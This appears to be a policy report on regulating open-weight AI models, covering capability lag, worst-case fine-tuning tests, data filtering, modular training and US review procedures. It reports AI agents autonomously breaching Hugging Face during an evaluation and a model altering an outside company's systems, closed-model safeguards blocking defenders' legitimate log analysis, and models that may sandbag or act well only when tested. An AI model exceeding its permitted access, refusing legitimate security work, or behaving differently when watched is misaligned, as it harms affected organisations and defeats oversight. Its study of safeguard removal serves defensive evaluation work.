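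It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven in July 2026. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimates in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models. The gap would close if that continued. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the general lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the cyber gap had "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed model from June on three new and better-protected networks.

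Four to seven months is a reasonable planning figure for how long very large open-weight models take to catch up in cyber ability. Models that fit on a home graphics card take longer, though Epoch AI found in August 2025 that they caught up within a year.

### What blocking one model buys

Blocking a single release usually gains a regulator less time than the capability lag, because the block helps only until another developer publishes an equally capable model.

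Suppose that a regulator permanently blocks a model that would have added $50 million of harm a month. One month later a developer in another country, beyond the regulator's reach, publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Criminals download that one instead. The regulator has gained one month, and the benefit is:

gain = added harm per month × months gained = $50 million × 1 = $50 million

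Keeping the ban for ten years would only prolong the cost to the blocked developer and its customers, without raising this figure.

A gap of one month before a more capable model appears is realistic. The timeline in Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) has GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August, each better at cyber tasks than the one before. But blocking Amazon's Ergo would have gained no time, unless it had some dangerous ability that Kimi K3.1 Pro lacked. Ergo scored 323 on Raschka's index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, had been public for four weeks when Ergo was released.

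A month still helps defenders who have good tools. Those with access to Mythos Preview found an average of at least 2,000 vulnerabilities a month before GLM-5.3 came out. But someone then has to write, test and release a fix for each one, and users have to install it.

Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw is. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let an attacker read a victim's files and steal saved passwords. Software makers therefore can't consider a flaw closed once they have written the fix. An extra month to patch helps most where updates install automatically,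 and much less on old machines that nobody updates.

How defenders use a delay matters as much as how long it lasts. Suppose a model released today would cause 100 units of harm in its first month, then 80, 60, 40 and 20 as defenders fix the flaws it can exploit, totaling 300. If an equal model is released a month later instead, and defenders fix flaws at the same pace in the meantime, the harm starts at 80 and totals 200. If they wait for the release before they start, the harm still totals 300 but begins a month later. A delay therefore prevents harm only if defenders can find the flaws without the delayed model, which in practice requires access to a strong closed model.

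Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 probably reduced risk less than one imposed by a regulator could, because the company intended it partly for strengthening controls that anyone with the weights can remove. The company's public announcement still gave defenders two weeks' notice.

### Small steps and danger lines

If regulators compare each release only with the one before, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Aspen Digital, a technology policy group, quotes the security-testing company XBOW as saying that GLM-5.2 was not the next Mythos but would have been if released half a year earlier. Kimi K3 then scored eight points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. A regulator who accepted K3 because it added so little could accept each successor for the same reason.

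The regulator can avoid this by measuring every release against a fixed baseline, such as what criminals could do in January 2026. This shows more accurately how far the risk has grown, but it doesn't make blocking the newest model any more effective, because the earlier ones are still in circulation. The cumulative growth is a better reason for a rule that covers several developers at once. The delay would then last until a developer outside the rule caught up, which could take much longer than one month.

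The argument against restriction also fails for the first open-weight model to reach a dangerous level of capability, because no equally capable open model exists yet. GLM-5.3 was arguably such a model. Blocking its release would have delayed open access to that level of capability by about ten weeks, until the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, if no other developer had released an equally capable model sooner.

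The amount of harm done in those ten weeks is disputed. In early October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He argued that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month and little had visibly changed. That was before "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software such as GitLab. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits that he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. He still expects an acceleration of existing trouble rather than a sudden break. He also notes that an exploit is only one stage of an attack. A criminal using the Firefox exploit would still have to lure victims to a malicious page.

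The October disclosures don't establish that GLM-5.3 increased harm, because defenders can fix a flaw once it is disclosed, and closed models find flaws too. But one quiet month was also weak evidence of safety, since victims often discover a break-in late and attackers need time to adopt new tools.

### Attack and defence in different fields

In software, defenders have some lasting advantages. Kapoor and colleagues point out that defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do, and can use models to watch those systems for signs of a break-in. Defenders can also repair a flaw within days or weeks of learning about it, even if the repair reaches users late, so a delay of a month or two can matter.

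Biology is different because developing a vaccine takes months at best. A one-month block would spare the public one month of exposure but barely improve defences, as in the example where defenders did nothing with the time. To be useful, a delay would have to be much longer, so the rule would have to cover many more developers.

It is less certain whether open models add much to biological risk. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which language models gave would-be attackers no significant advantage over the internet, and suggest that lack of information may not be the main obstacle. Those studies tested much weaker models than today's. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a newer test by the non-profit SaferAI, in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and cyber tasks.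 GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks, all of which had both peaceful and harmful uses. The 2024 results are therefore a poor guide to current models, but the SaferAI test doesn't establish that a user could carry out an attack.

Defenders use open models too, so the added harm in the calculation above has to be the damage attackers cause with the model minus the damage defenders prevent with it. If defenders prevent more damage than attackers cause, blocking the release makes people less safe.

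The best-documented example of such help is a break-in at Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attacker uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, then collected passwords and other credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. AI agents did all of this without human direction. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and the company then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events.

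Its staff first tried to analyze the records with leading closed models. This required submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model there also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company.

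When it published this account, Hugging Face didn't know which model had attacked it. The attackers turned out to be agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation. Fortune (2026) dates the attack to July 9–13 and reports that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed. So closed models carried out the attack, and the safeguards on other closed models hindered the defence.

Hugging Face makes money from open models and has a reason to tell this story, but it explicitly says the case is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Providers could solve part of the problem by verifying security teams and relaxing the filters for them, much as Anthropic did when it gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, but that wouldn't help a company that can't send its records to an outside provider.

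GLM-5.2 had been out for only a few weeks when Hugging Face needed it. If a regulator had blocked its release, the company would have had to use an older open-weight model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and nobody has tested how well that would have worked. Hugging Face advises other companies to prepare for an attack by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves, and a company that has done this loses little if the next release comes a month late.

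## Testing a model whose safeguards can be removed

To estimate the risk a release adds, a regulator has to know what people could do with the model. Testing an open-weight model only in the form its developer plans to publish can greatly underestimate this, because users can remove its safeguards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI asked gpt-oss, the open-weight model the company published in August 2025, questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The published version scored zero because it refused to answer. A version they had trained further, until it stopped refusing, beat the human experts' score of about 20%.

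The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains that a model's abilities set the upper limit on the help it could give a terrorist, and its safeguards only determine how much of that help gets through. A safety finding for a closed model therefore doesn't carry over to an open release. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), outside reviewers agreed that Amazon's closed model was safe to release with its trained refusals, content filters and continuous monitoring, but none of these safeguards would reliably survive an open release.

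A worst-case test measures what a capable adversary could get from a model after training it further. The testers decide what skills, money and data to assume the adversary has. They then do the training themselves and compare the result with models people can already use.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 to do more safety testing. Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary who had machine-learning expertise, could collect specialist data, and had at least a million dollars' worth of processor time, but lacked the resources to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts its weights to favour whatever succeeded.

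The team first produced a version of the larger gpt-oss model that refused almost nothing but kept its general abilities. The team then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far below a worrying level.

The team ran the biology version, which could browse the web, on four tests chosen by OpenAI and four from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. For one of OpenAI's tests, biologists with PhDs wrote out 52 laboratory procedures that they had used and that nobody could find online, then asked what had gone wrong when a step failed. Twelve experts took the same test to set a human benchmark. The team trained the cyber version on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles and tested it on harder, professional-level puzzles and on five simulated networks.

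The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it meaningfully helps novices create known threats. The team also ran the biology tests on three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Field | Effect of the further training | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
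|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Large gains on several tests, mostly from ending refusals and adding web browsing | One point better on one OpenAI test and worse on the others; about equal on SecureBio's | Usually the best, by small margins |
| Cybersecurity | Slight gain on professional puzzles, within the margin of error; no success on the networks without hints | Equal or worse | Not compared |

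OpenAI gave two reasons for release. First, the strengthened model was at most about as capable as o3, which was below the danger level. Second, another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests as gpt-oss did without browsing, so the marginal risk was small. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to release the model. OpenAI was right to assume that the refusals would not last. *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, from the Centre for Future Generations, reports that hundreds of versions without safeguards have appeared since.

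If anything, the comparison overstated gpt-oss's capabilities relative to other open-weight models, because the team gave those models no extra training. But the estimate of what gpt-oss could do is more likely to be too low than too high, because the training sets were small, the tools were basic, and the cyber puzzles included no newly discovered flaws in real software.

The cyber result in particular may not apply to other models. The team blamed the small gain on general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy tool use, which training on a few more puzzles couldn't fix. By contrast, Z.ai's large cyber gains between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 came from further training alone, though Z.ai may have spent far more than the adversary OpenAI imagined.

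### Worst-case tests since gpt-oss

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) read the documentation available as of October 2025 for ten widely downloaded families of language models, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI reported testing its model after deliberate tampering, though some of the other developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

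At least one developer did publish weights after a similar test in 2026. Thinking Machines, an American company led by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, released its model Inkling on July 15. It held back the weights of the lighter Inkling-Small until after testing, as Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It released them on July 30, according to its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

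Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These versions did about as well as existing open-weight models. The company also gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, including FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous abilities in the same fields. None of the four found a meaningful increase in risk over existing open models.

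This test was less demanding than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training its models to comply, but not training them to be better at biology or hacking, and its account includes no scores that outsiders could check. The conclusion also depends on Inkling being behind the frontier. The company acknowledges that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier, and that it hasn't settled what evidence should justify each step towards open weights.

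### Removing dangerous material from the training data

If a worst-case test finds that a model is too dangerous to publish, the developer needs a safeguard that survives further training. One option is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with 6.9-billion-parameter models they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

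Their filter worked in two stages. A program searched every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". If a document contained at least two, a small language model classified it as either about dangerous biology or only mentioning it. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search caught, which was 8% to 9% of the total.

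The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of a test of weapons-relevant biology, and the team found no loss of unrelated abilities. The team then trained the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, in 10,000 steps (small adjustments of the weights). The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

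Ten thousand steps isn't much for a determined attacker, since each of these training runs took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. O'Brien and colleagues think the greater obstacle is finding good training data. The research dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous dataset would also require expert knowledge. The difficulty of getting such data would probably stop an amateur, but it is a weaker barrier to a state or a well-funded group.

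A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example in a scientific paper. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the paper may not need the model much. But Casper and colleagues know of no direct test comparing a filtered model that has a search tool with a model that learned the subject in training.

The evidence for filtering comes from multiple-choice tests of small models that were not competitive even for their size. Such tests can be easy to game. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

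A developer's statement that it filtered its data means little without details. For gpt-oss, OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues found no clear difference in biological ability between that model and o4-mini, which had no such cut. Filtering works better for specialised knowledge than for general tendencies such as toxicity. It is unclear whether filtering could work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. This gap is serious because the best-documented dangers of the 2026 open-weight models are in cybersecurity.

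### Training for resistance to tampering

Developers can also try to train a model that has already learned dangerous material to resist later fine-tuning. The inventors of these methods often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues say that even the best methods last only several hundred fine-tuning steps when other researchers test them. The more durable methods tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

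O'Brien and colleagues tested one such method, circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material. Unlike filtering, it kept models from using dangerous biological information in a document they were given. But it quickly lost its effect when the team fine-tuned the models, even on harmless text. Combining circuit breaking with filtering protected models better than either method alone, though no combination stopped every attack the team tried.

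### Modular training

With filtering, a developer that wants to sell a model with full knowledge of virology to vetted laboratories, and publish one without it, has to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAM for getting both from one training run. AE Studio, a software company, did the research with Anthropic.

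For each sensitive subject, GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer of the model. When the model trains on virology text, it uses its general weights and the virology module to predict the next word, but most of the learning happens in the module. Sometimes the general weights are frozen. The developer can later delete the module, which removes most of the model's virology knowledge. With four modules, the developer can choose among 16 combinations of subjects to keep.

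The main experiment used models of 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the training text. Deleting a subject's module worked nearly as well as filtering that subject out of the training text, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore. Most of the knowledge came back when a model had instead been put through a method meant to erase it after training.

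The team measured each model's knowledge by comparing it with an ordinary model trained on all the data. A score of 0.5 in virology means the model predicts virology text only as well as the ordinary model did halfway through its training. Across seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, larger models fell further behind on this measure after losing their virology module, which is encouraging. But the measure is relative, and a large model without the module still predicts virology text better than a small model without it.

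GRAM may also work better than filtering when data is badly labelled. When the team removed the labels from half of the training text, GRAM confined more of the sensitive knowledge to removable modules than filtering kept out of the model.

The largest GRAM model is hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not used GRAM in any of its products, and that the experiments measured text prediction, not performance on real tasks. Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions, as any useful assistant must. Some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

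Anthropic mentioned this research in a July 2026 statement on open weights as one method that might make open models safer. It argued that testing should determine whether open models add risk and whether developers can reduce that risk. Anthropic sells closed models, but such testing would also help open developers, because a company that had found a lasting safeguard could prove it.

### What the tests cannot show

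A worst-case test shows only the most that its testers managed to get out of a model, and another team with better data or more patience might get more. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing open-weight models, several of which concern this uncertainty. There are two sets of software for tampering tests, but neither covers the full range of changes that users can make. Results vary with the training settings, and a safeguard that holds against one kind of change may fail against another. Researchers don't yet know which attacks a tester can safely leave out, so there is no agreed point at which a model has passed.

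Any test result also goes out of date. Web browsing accounted for much of the improvement in the biology version of gpt-oss, so a similar tool released after a test could make a model more capable without any change to its weights. Wallace and colleagues cite studies in which software that divides a cyberattack among several copies of a model improved the results, but they did not use such software themselves. New data could also make a model more capable. Wallace and colleagues warn that someone could train gpt-oss on the biology documents that OpenAI removed from its training data.

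Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, one of Inkling's outside testers, looked for this along with scheming and sabotage. Worst-case training partly protects against a model that deliberately does badly, because it rewards success. O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies in which a little fine-tuning brought out abilities that a model had not shown before. Worst-case training is less useful for judging how a model will behave unsupervised, since a model that acts well whenever it detects a test will pass.

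Test scores are also an imperfect guide to real attacks, because the same score can mean serious danger in one kind of attack and little in another. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker looking for flaws in public source code can make hundreds of attempts in private, but so many failures on a live network would probably raise an alarm.

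Low scores are more informative than high ones. A model that cannot get through a simplified network without hints almost certainly lacks skills it would need to attack a real company. A model with a high score could still fail in practice, because the test may have had no active defenders or, in biology, no laboratory work.

### A minimum evidence file

Despite these limits, a reviewer can ask for enough evidence to avoid the worst mistakes. No published study reports how long a complete file takes to prepare, so the times below are rough estimates except where the table names a source. They assume the developer already has suitable tests and computers.

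| Item | What the developer provides | Time and expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Model record | A digital fingerprint of the weights, and the tools and settings used in each test | A day for the developer's engineers |
| Test without refusals | Biology and cyber scores for a version trained to comply | One to two weeks for a few fine-tuning engineers, with a specialist in each field to interpret the results |
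| Test after specialised training | Scores for versions trained to be as capable as possible in each field, with the budget stated | Four to eight weeks for a reinforcement learning team and specialists; over $1 million in computing to match the adversary in Wallace and colleagues |
| Comparison | The same tests on the best open-weight models and on a leading closed one | Several days for the same engineers |
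| Outside test | A report from an independent team with early access to the weights | Two to four weeks for specialists in cybersecurity and weapons |
| Proof of lasting safeguards, if the developer claims any | What it removed from the data, and the results of an outside attempt to restore it | For the small models of O'Brien and colleagues, 1.5 days of filtering on 80 processors and 17 hours on two for each attempt; far more for a large model |
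| Known gaps | Abilities and tools nobody tested, and events that should prompt a new test | A day for the people who ran the tests |

The reviewer would have to trust the developer on some of this. A developer could in theory use cryptography to prove what it left out of its training data, but Casper and colleagues report that this takes far too much computation for a large model. The outside attempt to restore the knowledge is the better check because it tests the result of the filtering and doesn't depend on the developer's records.

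Specialised training is the most expensive part of testing, and not every developer should have to do it. In the gpt-oss study, most of the gain in biology came from ending refusals and adding a browser, which a much cheaper test would have detected. If a developer's model, with refusals removed and a browser added, scores well below an open-weight model that is already public, the developer could reasonably skip specialised training. Skipping it is riskier in cybersecurity, where Z.ai's experience suggests that specialised training can make a large difference.

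Good tests are expensive to create, as the $200,000 dataset shows, and once they are public, developers can train their models to pass them. A reviewer could maintain a private set and run it on every model, which would spare small companies the cost and make the results comparable.

Developers can prepare much of the file before a model is finished. OpenAI ran its tests on a near-final version of gpt-oss with abilities similar to the published model's. Early results hold only if the model changes little afterwards. A developer that keeps training during a preview, as Mistral did with Large 4, should at least repeat the test without refusals on the final weights.

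## How a government can review a model in days or weeks

A government that wants to check a developer's test results has to do so before the weights are public. The United States set up a pre-release review procedure in June 2026, but it is voluntary and largely secret, and reportedly leaves out open-weight models. Officials who review mergers and foreign investments have worked to legal deadlines for decades. Using their methods, a government could finish most reviews of open-weight models in about ten days.

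### The executive order of June 2, 2026

President Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 that gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, though some industry officials wanted 14. He rejected the draft hours before the signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm. The version he signed on June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, allows up to 30 days.

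The procedure starts with a classified benchmark of cyber ability. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop the benchmark and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence and cyber defence agency, consults other officials and then decides whether a model has reached that level.

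A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. This early access is meant to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer. This order suits a closed model, which a company can easily offer to a few customers first. A developer of open-weight models might have to add a partner stage it hadn't planned. The benchmark covers only cyber ability, so the procedure doesn't use a developer's biology results.

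The order expressly gives officials no power to require a licence, permit or clearance to develop or publish a model. Under this order, they can advise against a release but can't forbid it. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, points out that the government has no deadline for telling a developer whether its model is covered. The 30-day limit therefore applies to only part of the wait.

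CAISI separately tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements. It signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News CAISI Google Microsoft xAI May 2026* (2026). Its tests are unclassified, and NIST includes biological and chemical weapons in CAISI's remit. A developer that wants the government's view on both hacking and biology may have to deal with two agencies.

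### The order against Fable and Mythos

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration restricted two models through export controls instead of the new procedure. On June 12 it suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's closed models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports. Export controls can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and the directive applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company said it would have to switch off both models for every customer, including Americans, to comply.

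The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. It had reviewed national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). But *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that Anthropic still hadn't been told what had prompted the restrictions. Without a stated concern or a deadline, a company can't know what evidence would end such an order or when it would end.

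The June 2 order doesn't prevent this from happening again. WSGR Data Advisor notes that the order's licensing clause doesn't mention export controls, and that a model the NSA designates as covered is a strong candidate for them. Submitting a model could therefore increase a developer's risk of a sudden restriction. But industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review could also go badly if safety concerns emerged later (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). OpenAI delayed its newest models while officials finished the framework.

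If Anthropic had already published the weights, the directive could not have removed them from anyone's machine.

### How open-weight models came to be left out

The administration had finished the framework by August 3, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), and presented it to technology companies the next day. Ramkumar reported that the framework covers only closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, and exempts open-weight models from US companies. His sources thought companies and officials might disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to take part, but thought Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, might not have to.

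*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. The exemption's treatment of foreign models is less clear, but this makes little practical difference because a Chinese developer has no obvious reason to volunteer for an NSA test.

Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials at the same meeting said they might include open-weight models later. The administration has not announced this change since.

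It has not explained the exemption either. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons: users can remove a model's safeguards after the review, and the government wants American companies to publish more models that can compete with Chinese ones. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said the administration is "extremely interested" in ways to build up American open-source AI.

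The White House had still not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then, more than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked for its release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the August preview. These developers therefore can't prepare for a review that may later apply to them.

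The heads of Meta and Nvidia, which both publish model weights, signed a voluntary accord of September 29 along with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Its main commitments are internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". An auditor could check that a company follows its own testing rules, but that would not replace a government test of a particular model before release.

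### Whether the exclusion is justified

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defends the exclusion in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). His argument has four steps:

1. Users can modify an open-weight model as soon as its weights are public.
2. A government test of the original would soon be out of date, and might give users false confidence.
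3. Reviews cost time and money, which small American developers can least afford.
4. Including open-weight models would therefore help China without making the public much safer.

The second step is right about safeguards but mostly wrong about abilities. The NSA's benchmark measures what a model can do, and anyone who downloads the model gets those abilities, even if its refusals are later removed. Further training can add to them, as Z.ai's did with GLM-5.3, which is a reason to test a strengthened version rather than skip the test. The third step is a serious objection to a months-long review, but a much weaker one to a ten-day review that a developer can plan for.

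Oktenli also wants open-weight developers to provide repeatable tests of their models' abilities, digital fingerprints of the weights and details of training. This is much of what a reviewer would need. He disagrees with supporters of review mainly about whether the government should check this information before release.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues the opposite:

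1. The government reviews closed models because their abilities could do serious harm.
2. An open-weight model can have the same abilities.
3. A developer's decision to publish the weights doesn't make those abilities less dangerous.
4. The same review should therefore cover both kinds of model.

His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would exempt that version from review. Version 1.1 may also have been outside the framework if officials didn't consider it state-of-the-art.

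MacCarthy's premises are sound, and his case is stronger because nobody can recall published weights. But his conclusion doesn't show how much a review would achieve. In 2026 closed models reached the most dangerous cyber abilities first, so the NSA could learn about those abilities by testing closed models. The open-weight models that were best at hacking were Chinese, and there is no public evidence that Amazon's Ergo was better at attacks than Kimi K3.1 Pro. A review of American open-weight models might well have caught nothing dangerous that year.

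MacCarthy also addresses the objection that users can strip out safeguards. He says they can do the same to closed models through distillation or fine-tuning. This is his weakest point, because the developer of a closed model can watch for both and close the accounts responsible. He would ban models that fail their review, and notes that US law can be applied to hosting platforms and cloud companies. Such a ban would do little about models small enough to run on a laptop, and the June order gives officials no power to impose it.

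The best argument for the exclusion is therefore that reviewers would rarely find anything, not that a review would be meaningless. That argument fails once an American developer publishes a model that leads in a dangerous ability, and officials can't tell in advance which model this will be. A short check of every leading release would cover that case with only a modest burden, provided most models pass quickly.

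### Reviews that already have a deadline

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the US competition authorities and wait before completing it. The European Commission runs a similar system. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that the Treasury chairs, examines foreign purchases for threats to national security, often using classified information.

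| Review | First phase | Longer second phase | If officials miss the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mergers | 30 days, or 15 for cash tender offers | Until the companies supply the requested data, then usually 30 days | The companies may complete the deal |
| EU mergers | 25 working days, or 35 if the companies offer concessions | 90 working days, extendable to 125 | The deal counts as approved |
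| US foreign investment | 30 days for a short declaration, 45 for a full notice | 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary cases and 15 for the president to decide | No automatic approval |

In all three systems, the review clock starts only when officials have the information they need, so companies have a strong reason to submit everything at once. But officials can shift the delay to before the clock starts. In complicated EU cases, companies may spend months discussing drafts with the Commission before they formally file.

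In the merger systems, the first phase is short because officials only have to decide whether a deal needs a closer look. US authorities made the burdensome "second request" for data in about 2% of notified deals in fiscal 2023, and the European Commission clears more than 90% of its cases in the first phase. Approval by default prevents a busy agency from delaying a deal by not getting to it.

CFIUS is slower. In 2023, more than half of its full notices went into the second phase. Congress created the short declaration in 2018 partly to speed up simple cases.

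The saving from two phases is easy to calculate. Suppose every model waits ten days, and one in ten then waits another 20. The average wait is:

10 + (0.1 × 20) = 12 days

If every model had the full review, the average would be 30.

Most CFIUS filings are voluntary, and companies make them largely because clearance protects a deal from being undone later. The June order's voluntary system offers developers no comparable protection. The government could give developers a reason to file by promising not to impose export controls over facts they had already disclosed. That promise would also have addressed the uncertainty that Anthropic faced in June.

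### Where the comparison with mergers fails

Mistakenly approving the release of a model's weights is more serious than mistakenly approving a merger, because nobody can undo the publication of weights. Officials can undo a merger, although doing so is costly and sometimes incomplete. CFIUS, for example, made the Chinese company Kunlun sell the dating app Grindr years after buying it.

Because an open-weight model cannot be recalled after release, a reviewer should delay it on weaker evidence than a merger authority would need. Suppose a month's delay would cost a developer and its customers $10 million, and would prevent $50 million of harm if the model is dangerous. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. If officials could recall the model later and prevent half of the harm that way, the delay itself would prevent only $25 million, so the chance of danger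 would have to be above 40%.

Approval by default is reasonable for a model that trails a public open-weight model on every dangerous ability, because a mistaken approval would add little harm. But a model that leads on any such ability should go into the second phase automatically, so that an overworked agency can't approve it by failing to act.

A merger review also consists largely of reading documents and questioning competitors, while a model review requires experiments, which can fail or give unclear results. Companies that do business in the United States or Europe can't easily escape merger law by signing the contract elsewhere, but a developer in Beijing can publish weights that Americans download the same day.

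### Staff, money and computing

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April, it hired and fired a director within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute now runs it as acting director. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to make CAISI permanent in law, thinks it needs nearly $100 million a year.

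Basic tests need not use much of that money. Even Ergo runs on a single server in its most compact version. Specialised training is far more expensive. OpenAI assumed its imagined adversary would use at least $1 million of computing, so repeating that work on ten models could consume CAISI's entire budget. A reviewer with little money should require the developer to do this training and should then check the resulting model.

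Staff time is a harder limit. In autumn 2026 the three leading open-weight releases came within five weeks, a rate of about 30 a year. If one team handles one model at a time, a 30-day review of each would take 900 team-days a year, or about two and a half teams working every day of the year. The two-phase system would take 360 team-days, or about one team, but in practice it would need at least two because releases come in clusters.

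Outside laboratories could supply some of the staff. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes using federally funded research centres such as MITRE and Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and they don't rely on AI developers for funding. They would also provide a check on the NSA, which currently sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu accepts that adding an assessor would take more time.

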